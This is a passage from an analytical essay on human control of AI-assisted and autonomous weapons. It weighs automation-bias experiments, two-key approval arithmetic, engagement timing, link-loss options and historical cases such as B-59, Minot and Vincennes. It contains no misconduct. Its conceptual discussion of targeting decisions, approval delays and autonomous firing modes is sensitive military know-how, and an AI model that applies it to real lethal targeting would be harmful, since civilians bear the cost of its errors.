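Accounts of Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza differ. Kahn and colleagues report that Israeli forces used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorists and describes its systems as tools for analysts. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), drawing on Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, repeats the most serious allegation, that officers spent as little as twenty seconds on a suggestion before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Abraham, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the check was whether the target was a man, which would not stop a strike on a male civilian whom the system had wrongly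 flagged, however long the officer took.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, write that the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the rules allowed attacks on weak evidence, and even a careful reviewer might have approved many wrong targets. Neither account comes from an official inquiry that checked the records.

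It is also unclear what part AI played when American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues say that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps to identify targets, and that senior commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. This does not establish that Maven or any other AI system proposed the school as a target, and there appears to be no published official finding on that point. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is relevant to Minab but is not evidence of what happened there.

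If outdated data caused the strike, as reports suggest, the same record would have misled a human approver, who would have needed a current view of the building to catch the mistake. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The guided bomb hit the coordinates people had given it. According to Cummings, those coordinates were wrong because of faulty maps and a poor review, and the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away.

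### Which remedies researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people judge the case before they see the machine's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found that this made them less susceptible to misleading advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It suggests the same remedy but calls the evidence for it preliminary.

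Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had already answered when the advice arrived, yet in the drone task most abandoned their answers whenever the robot disagreed. Having operators judge before they see the machine's advice may help only if they have enough information to stand by their decisions.

Warnings have a mixed record. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one kind of pattern. The table shows how often participants misclassified that kind in this phase and in a second one.

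| Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI advice without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning barely reduced errors in the first phase, though fewer of the people who received it repeated the mistake later. That fits the drone experiments, in which participants followed a robot despite its own warning that it could be wrong. A console label saying that the software makes mistakes would probably not prevent many errors.

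Explanations can help or do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that the best designs make people examine a recommendation critically and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Operators who read "matches known launcher" may feel reassured without learning anything they can check. A display that showed the vehicle beside pictures of a launcher and a water tanker would let them compare it with both.

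Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring operators to think for a period before the advice appears, or showing it only when they ask. They point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals. The West Point comparison is encouraging about training, though it did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. None of these studies tested a remedy on soldiers who were approving attacks.

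### Overruling a machine that is right to refuse

The override to fire creates the opposite danger, that people will release the weapon after an ethical governor has correctly blocked the attack. There is very little research on this.

Kahn and colleagues report a high rate of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but their method of counting makes it hard to tell how often people rejected good advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had such advice. The researchers report 516, so they appear to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate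 distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The drone experiments are slightly reassuring. Participants who initially identified a target as an enemy were more likely to change their minds than those who initially identified a civilian. The robot's disagreement therefore dissuaded people from attacking more readily than it persuaded them to attack. But the participants had no comrades under fire and no commander waiting for a result. They were also responding to an opinion, whereas a governor's refusal blocks an action the soldier has already chosen, which may provoke more resistance.

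The Vincennes case is less reassuring. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew disregarded correct information that should have made them hesitate, and an override to fire would allow operators to do the same. They did not overrule a governor, however, because Aegis had not refused to fire.

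A direct test would not be difficult to design. Soldiers could work with a governor that blocked some attacks correctly and others by mistake, and researchers could record which refusals they overruled. Existing simulations offer a starting point, such as *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), which created a battlefield task to study how a system's autonomy affects people's decisions to attack. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can say whether soldiers would use an override mostly to correct the governor's mistakes or mostly to release attacks that it was right to stop.

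### Certifying the weapon instead

In her Technology and Society article, Cummings concludes that people should exercise control earlier. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. A pilot releasing a weapon must also fly the aircraft, watch for enemy missiles and decide under stress whether anything looks wrong. She doubts that this amounts to meaningful human control, and proposes "meaningful human certification" in two layers:

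1. Before the attack, a senior person certifies that the target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so.
2. Before the weapon enters service, its makers and the military prove through rigorous testing that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances. It must also have safeguards against hacking.

Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges, because it hits them more accurately than a pilot would. If tests showed that a weapon was also better than people against moving targets, she believes armies would be obliged to use it. She would also end the rule that protects American arms manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, to give them more reason to test honestly.

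The experiments support Cummings's criticism of last-second approval but do not show that certification would work. She concedes that engineers have not solved certification. In 2019 they could not predict when a vision system would misidentify an object, and her example was software that failed to recognise a school bus lying on its side. Vision systems have improved since then, but an enemy will still look for situations that the testers left out. The embassy bombing is also a problem for her proposal, because the mistake occurred in the first layer, where people had time to check. She answers that it was at least clear who was accountable.

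Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that people should keep the decision to fire in close ground combat. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but argues that it cannot replace human judgement about intent, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

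The story could support either side, since a person with every advantage available made the fatal kind of mistake. Ramos and Cummings agree about more than their titles suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and in 2019 Cummings wanted people to keep identifying moving targets. They disagree about whether better technology could ever change that. Ramos thinks the limits are built into how AI works, while Cummings would decide based on test results.

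Certification could also test the approver. Testers could give trained operators the real display, the usual time limit and a long run of correct recommendations, then insert a few wrong ones and count how many the operators caught. If the weapon and operator together made no fewer mistakes than the weapon alone, the army could not claim the operator's approval as a safeguard.

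## What a second key adds and what the delay costs

A second approver may catch some of a weapon's mistakes that the first misses, but will help less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Each extra decision also takes time, during which a target may escape or an incoming missile may arrive.

### How often two people make the same mistake

Suppose each key-holder wrongly approves an unlawful attack with probability p. If their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly approve it with probability p × p. But two people with the same training and the same screen often go wrong together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two people always make the same mistakes. The chance that both wrongly approve is then

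p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each person has a 0.1 probability (p) of wrongly approving an unlawful attack and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0, the probability that both approve it is 0.01, or one in a hundred. If r is 0.5, that probability rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, and once one person has wrongly approved an attack, there is a 55% chance that the other will too.

A second key also makes it more likely that somebody will refuse a lawful attack, because one refusal is enough to block it. If each person wrongly refuses with probability q, the chance that at least one of them does so is

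2q − q² − r·q(1 − q)

The table uses 0.1 for both p and q.

| Arrangement | Unlawful attacks approved | Lawful attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% |
| Two approvers, r = 0 | 1% | 19% |
| Two approvers, r = 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two approvers, r = 1 | 10% | 10% |

As the correlation r rises, the second key prevents fewer unlawful attacks and blocks fewer lawful ones. When r is 1, the second person only adds delay.

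The calculation treats p as fixed, but people may look less carefully if they know a colleague will check. If adding a second key made each person wrongly approve 20% of unlawful attacks instead of 10%, and r was still 0.5, the pair would approve 12% of them, compared with 10% for one careful person deciding alone.

### Why key-holders make the same mistakes

Two approvers share one source of information if they read the same screen, or separate screens that draw on one database. If that database still lists a school as a barracks, the second approver will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

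Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, writes that most of the crew of the Vincennes had data correctly identifying an Iranian airliner in 1988, yet none of eighteen sailors and officers would question its designation as an attacking fighter. Fleischman puts much of the blame on the software that shared radar tracks between ships, which had given the airliner a label recently used for a fighter coming in to land. Accounts differ on whether the system or the crew first misidentified the aircraft, but in either case the eighteen people did not act as separate checks.

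Rank can have the same effect if the key-holders are an operator and an immediate superior, as in Arkin and colleagues' design. If the superior has already said yes, an operator with doubts must contradict the person who writes their appraisals. An army could easily reduce this pressure by having both people record their decisions before either sees the other's. It could also choose a second key-holder from outside the operator's unit, though that person would know less about the mission.

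### The Soviet submarine B-59

Nuclear forces have long required two people to agree. The best-known case of someone withholding agreement occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains of B-59 and three other submarines had oral instructions to use their nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. Washington had told Moscow that its ships would drop harmless explosive charges as a signal to surface, but the captains later said this message never reached them.

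In the most famous account, Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still under water. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of the political officer and of Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Arkhipov refused. The National Interest's *Exposed* adds that two officers' approval would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard.

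The National Security Archive pieced together a different scene from other Soviet officers' recollections. B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns close by. Savitsky thought a war had started and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. He tried to go below, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

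The sources also disagree about how far the order got. The Archive says it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, says the crew closed the torpedo tube doors afterwards, which suggests preparations had begun. None of these officers had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but when he spoke in 1997 about that night, he mentioned neither a nuclear weapon nor his own role.

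If Orlov was right, the need for another officer's consent may have prevented a nuclear attack. In the later version, no formal rule mattered, and Savitsky changed his mind because Arkhipov had seen a signal Savitsky had missed. A second officer beside Savitsky in the control room might have been just as frightened and wrong. Arkhipov was also the senior of the two, which made it easier for him to object. The case is better evidence for giving a second person a separate view of events than for giving that person a key. It is weak evidence about judging legality, because the officers on the tower had to decide whether the Americans were attacking.

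### The warheads that left Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried nuclear warheads from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the US defense secretary, traces the mistake to a change of plan. The bomber was supposed to carry two racks of cruise missiles, normally six to a rack, with the warheads removed. Staff at Minot changed the plan to use a different rack in place of one of the two but did not update the documents crews used in their daily work, so the crews collected a rack that still had its warheads.

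Four groups should have noticed the error: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the missiles out, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. The crew at the store did not check properly, and the other three groups did not follow the procedure at all. If each group had missed such an error one time in ten, independently of the rest, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times. But their checks were not independent, because they all believed that the missiles were harmless and each later group could assume that an earlier one had checked.

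The checks had been weakening for years. Some crews told to "verify" a missile's payload did not think they had to look at it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* describes how staff had once used orange cones and several placards to distinguish nuclear missiles from harmless ones, but by 2007 used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover.

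After the missiles were unloaded from the aircraft at Barksdale, the crew that came to tow them away had no special information and no reason to suspect a mistake, but they found the warheads because they followed the procedure and looked. A key-holder for an autonomous weapon should likewise have to report a detail they could learn only by looking at the target, such as how many people are standing near a truck. The Defense Science Board recommended a similar check for the warheads when it asked the Air Force to bring back serial numbers and signatures. Recording this kind of detail takes a few seconds, so it suits a slow attack better than an urgent one.

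The crews at Minot were checking a physical fact, so the case does not show whether a second person would notice that an order was unlawful.

### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* reports that Hering had assumed there were checks to prevent one man from ordering a launch on a whim. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts that he also told an Air Force board that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force replied that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. It took him out of missile training, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service.

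Two officers in a launch centre must both turn their keys, so neither can launch alone. But the codes they check confirm only that the order is authentic. Neither officer learns why the president gave it or whom the missiles will kill, so having a second officer does not help in judging whether the order is lawful.

There is no second key further up either. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS that there is "not a two-man rule at the very top". Military leaders advise the president and help confirm that the order is authentic, but the president does not need their agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. Soldiers must obey only lawful orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, answers critics of this system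 by saying that the military's integrity can be counted on. But integrity cannot help a launch officer who sees only a code, though it might help a general who is talking to the president.

The key-holders in Arkin and colleagues' design would be better informed than Hering, because the system shows the operator each prohibition that the attack would break. They would lose this advantage if the second person only had to confirm a valid code. How key-holders are selected also matters, because two people chosen for their readiness to obey will tend to approve the same unlawful order. According to Slate, the Air Force's psychiatric screening was supposed to weed out trainees who asked questions.

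### How much time there is

The engagement window is the time between detecting a target and the last moment at which attacking it is useful. Any approval has to fit into this window, along with aiming and the munition's travel time.

The time available to respond is shortest in close defence against missiles. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the US Navy created such weapons for responses "that exceed human reaction times". The Phalanx gun usually detects a missile about 6,000 yards away, needs about three seconds to react and opens fire at 2,000 yards, according to Naval Gazing, a blog about warships. Many supersonic anti-ship missiles travel at between half a mile and a mile per second, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. These figures give a rough estimate of how long a person would have. The speed of the slowest missile in the table is assumed.

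| Speed of the missile | Time from detection to opening fire | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second (assumed) | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Half a mile per second | 4.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| One mile per second | 2.3 seconds | None |

One person might be able to approve a shot in time against the slowest missile. Against the faster missiles, even a single approver would usually be too late, and so would a supervisor trying to stop a mistaken shot.

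A ship that defends itself with missiles can engage an attacking missile further out, but the interceptor takes time to reach it. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists a Sea Sparrow flight time of 25 seconds to a target 6.5 kilometres away. An attacking missile at the assumed 300 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in that time, so the ship would have to launch when the attacker was still 14 kilometres away. Crews do sometimes decide this quickly. The crew of the destroyer USS Carney, which faced attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and choose a response, Task & Purpose reports.

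Decisions elsewhere take longer, as the table shows.

| Decision or check | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one of the CBU-105's small munitions after their release | Seconds | CNAS |
| The Patriot crew's decision about the British Tornado in 2003 | About a minute | British Ministry of Defence |
| A president's decision on whether to answer a nuclear attack | Under 10 minutes, by some estimates | Congressional Research Service |
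| The first check of the weapons in the store at Minot | About 45 minutes | Defense Science Board |
| Military decisions in Ukraine | Hours before AI, minutes with it | Anna Mysyshyn, in Oliverio |

Bridges and bunkers do not move, so an army can usually take hours to approve an attack on one. If it approves the attack in a minute, it has normally chosen to hurry. Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified to Congress in September 2026, gave Ukraine as an example but presented no measurements. There appear to be no published measurements of how much time a second approver adds.

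### One engagement under three arrangements

An invented case shows how errors and delay combine. An armed drone watches a road for mobile rocket launchers, which can reach a tunnel 30 seconds after its software identifies them. All the numbers are assumptions:

- Of every 1,000 vehicles that the software identifies as launchers, 950 are launchers and 50 are civilian trucks.
- Each approver wrongly approves attacks on 10% of the trucks and wrongly refuses attacks on 10% of the launchers. The correlation between two approvers' errors is 0.5.
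- An approver needs 10 seconds for three-quarters of the vehicles and 20 seconds for the rest, with the same error rates for both. A second approver starts when the first has finished.
- If people have only a veto, the drone fires after 5 seconds. In that time a supervisor stops 40% of the attacks on trucks and wrongly stops 2% of those on launchers.

| | One approval | Two approvals | Veto only |
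|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks attacked, out of 50 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Launchers missed, out of 950 | 95 | 341 | 19 |
| Time before the drone fires | 10 or 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |

A system that requires two approvals misses so many launchers mainly because approval takes too long. For a quarter of the vehicles, the two approvers need a combined 40 seconds, and by then the vehicle is in the tunnel. This delay accounts for about 238 of the missed launchers, and mistaken refusals account for the other 103.

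Requiring one approval instead of allowing a veto spares 25 trucks but misses 76 more launchers, or about three for each truck spared. Requiring a second approval spares about three more trucks but misses another 246 launchers, or 84 for each truck. Whether either trade-off is justified depends on what the missed launchers do next. A launcher that hides may never fire again, or it may shell a town that night. The veto column depends heavily on the assumed 40%, and a supervisor with more time or a better display could stop many more of the mistaken attacks.

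If the launchers needed a minute to reach the tunnel, two approvers would always finish in time. The drone would then attack about 3 trucks and miss 138 launchers. The second key would add 19 missed launchers for each truck it spared. Making the two approvers more independent would not improve this ratio, because it would increase the trucks spared and the launchers missed in the same proportion. With equal error rates, the ratio is 950 to 50, which is the ratio of launchers to trucks among the vehicles the software picks out.

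A second key is therefore more useful when more of the requests are unlawful. If half of all requests to overrule an ethical governor would lead to an unlawful attack, a second key-holder would block one lawful attack for each unlawful one prevented, instead of 19. This is a good reason to require two people to approve an override to fire, even if one person can approve an ordinary attack. The advantage would shrink if most overrides only corrected errors caused by outdated maps, and nobody has measured how many would.

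### Deciding before launch

Two people can approve an attack without rushing if they do so before the weapon is launched. They would set the area it may search, the targets it may attack and the time it must stop, and the weapon would need no further approval within those limits.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, defends this approach in his paper for CNAS. He thinks it is neither realistic nor desirable to require people to supervise every weapon throughout an attack, with the power to stop it. The CBU-105 releases 40 munitions that attack within seconds, so supervising each would take 40 operators. He warns that such a rule could lead commanders to use unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians. This is a strong argument against requiring a separate approval for each munition, but a weaker one against requiring a second approval to release all 40, which would need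 only one more person.

Limits set in advance rely on information that gets older as the weapon travels. Work describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which flew towards an enemy ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached by then. At an assumed speed of 30 knots, a ship could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. After twenty minutes, the area would be about 314 square nautical miles. If waiting for a second approval extended the time from ten minutes to twenty, the missile might have to search four times as much sea, with more merchant ships in it. The delay can therefore lead the missile to attack the wrong ship, as well as to miss its target.

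### Turning both keys at once

Two approvers can also save time by working in parallel, with both receiving the request at the same moment and deciding separately. In the launcher example, they would always finish within 20 seconds and get the same results as two approvers with a full minute, with about 3 trucks attacked and 138 launchers missed. Parallel keys also weaken the influence of rank, since neither person knows what the other has decided. The fixed order of messages in the 2009 design need not prevent parallel approval, because the system could hold the second message until the first arrived.

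The arrangement needs more staff, since two trained people must watch every request from the beginning. Neither can question the other's reasons, and a second person who sees only the original request may miss a doubt that a colleague would have mentioned.

At Minot, the check at the storage site was supposed to finish before any other work began, but to save time, crews routinely hooked the missiles to the towing vehicle before the check was finished. Two-key authorisation should avoid this shortcut. Two people can safely judge an attack at the same time, but the weapon should not start arming until both have agreed.

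### Separate rules for missiles and for people

The time available for a decision supports a stricter rule for attacks on people than for defence against missiles. A ship's gun could fire at incoming missiles unless a supervisor vetoed it. An attack on people would need one approval, and an override to allow firing would need two approvals.

This is harder to apply when a weapon can do both jobs. Kunstmann lists aircraft as well as missiles among the targets of close-in weapons, and a crewed aircraft may look like a missile for the few seconds that matter. Attacks can also mix fast and slow targets. The Houthis once fired twelve drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, and a crew under such an attack might have minutes for one target and seconds for the next. Armies could ask two people to approve switching on the automatic mode, since that decision is usually made before any missiles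 arrive, but the mode might then still be off when a surprise attack begins.

Even so, separate rules are more likely to survive a war than a single slow one. In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, describes what happened to the "cruiser rules", which required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, and in February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning. Governments restated the rules in treaties between the wars, but the United States, which had supported them, still waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Bell concludes that any country with autonomous weapons will be under immense pressure to loosen its restrictions when fighting an equal opponent. A rule that makes crews wait while missiles approach would probably be one of the first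 to be abandoned.

### When the link fails

Remote approval requires a working link, so somebody has to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact, and every option has a drawback.

| What the weapon does without a link | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stops attacking and returns or shuts down | It kills nobody without approval | An enemy can disarm it by jamming |
| Completes only an attack that people have already approved | Jamming does not save a target that people have chosen | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |
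| Shoots only at missiles coming towards it or the people it protects | It can still defend them | It may mistake an aircraft for a missile |
| Goes on choosing and attacking targets | Jamming gains the enemy little | An enemy or a fault can remove all human control |

Fleischman expects armies to be drawn to giving the weapon an emergency ability to act alone, because an enemy may cut the link. But an enemy could then remove the requirement for human approval by jamming the signal. Bell would allow only limited autonomous responses without a link, under strict conditions that people had programmed beforehand. This could cover shooting at incoming missiles, but it would be hard to extend to searching a town for armed men.

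In 1958 President Eisenhower approved "Positive Control", a system that let the authorities launch American bombers early in a crisis, according to the National Security Archive. As a precaution, the crews turned back at a set point unless they received a further order to attack. The crews could understand a late or garbled message, which an unmanned weapon may not be able to do.

Under a two-key rule, the link may fail after only one of the two messages has arrived. The system should discard that message when its time limit expires, because otherwise a single person could complete the pair hours later.

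### Whether speed is itself a danger

Delay can also be useful, because haste can start a fight that nobody wanted. This argument is most familiar from nuclear weapons. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think the United States should give up the option of launching before such missiles land. They point out that the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had launched missiles in response to one within 30 minutes would have started a global nuclear war. Without the option to launch quickly, a president would have to wait for better information.

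Other analysts reply that a quick option is not dangerous in itself, because the president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. In their view, having both options helps to deter an enemy. This argument holds only if a person makes the choice. A weapon in automatic mode will not wait for better information unless its designers have programmed it to, and a supervisor with three seconds to act cannot compensate if they have not.

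If the later accounts are right, a blocked stairway on B-59 delayed Savitsky long enough for Arkhipov to call him back. Two warships in a tense strait might not get such a lucky delay. If one shot down a patrol aircraft by mistake and the other's weapons automatically fired back, their governments could be at war before either captain knew what had happened.

That danger comes mostly from attacks on ships, aircraft and bases with people in them. An incoming missile carries no crew, so shooting it down seldom gives the other side a new reason to fight. A navy could therefore let its guns intercept missiles automatically but require two people to approve any strike on whoever launched them. The launcher might escape while they decided, and it might fire again.
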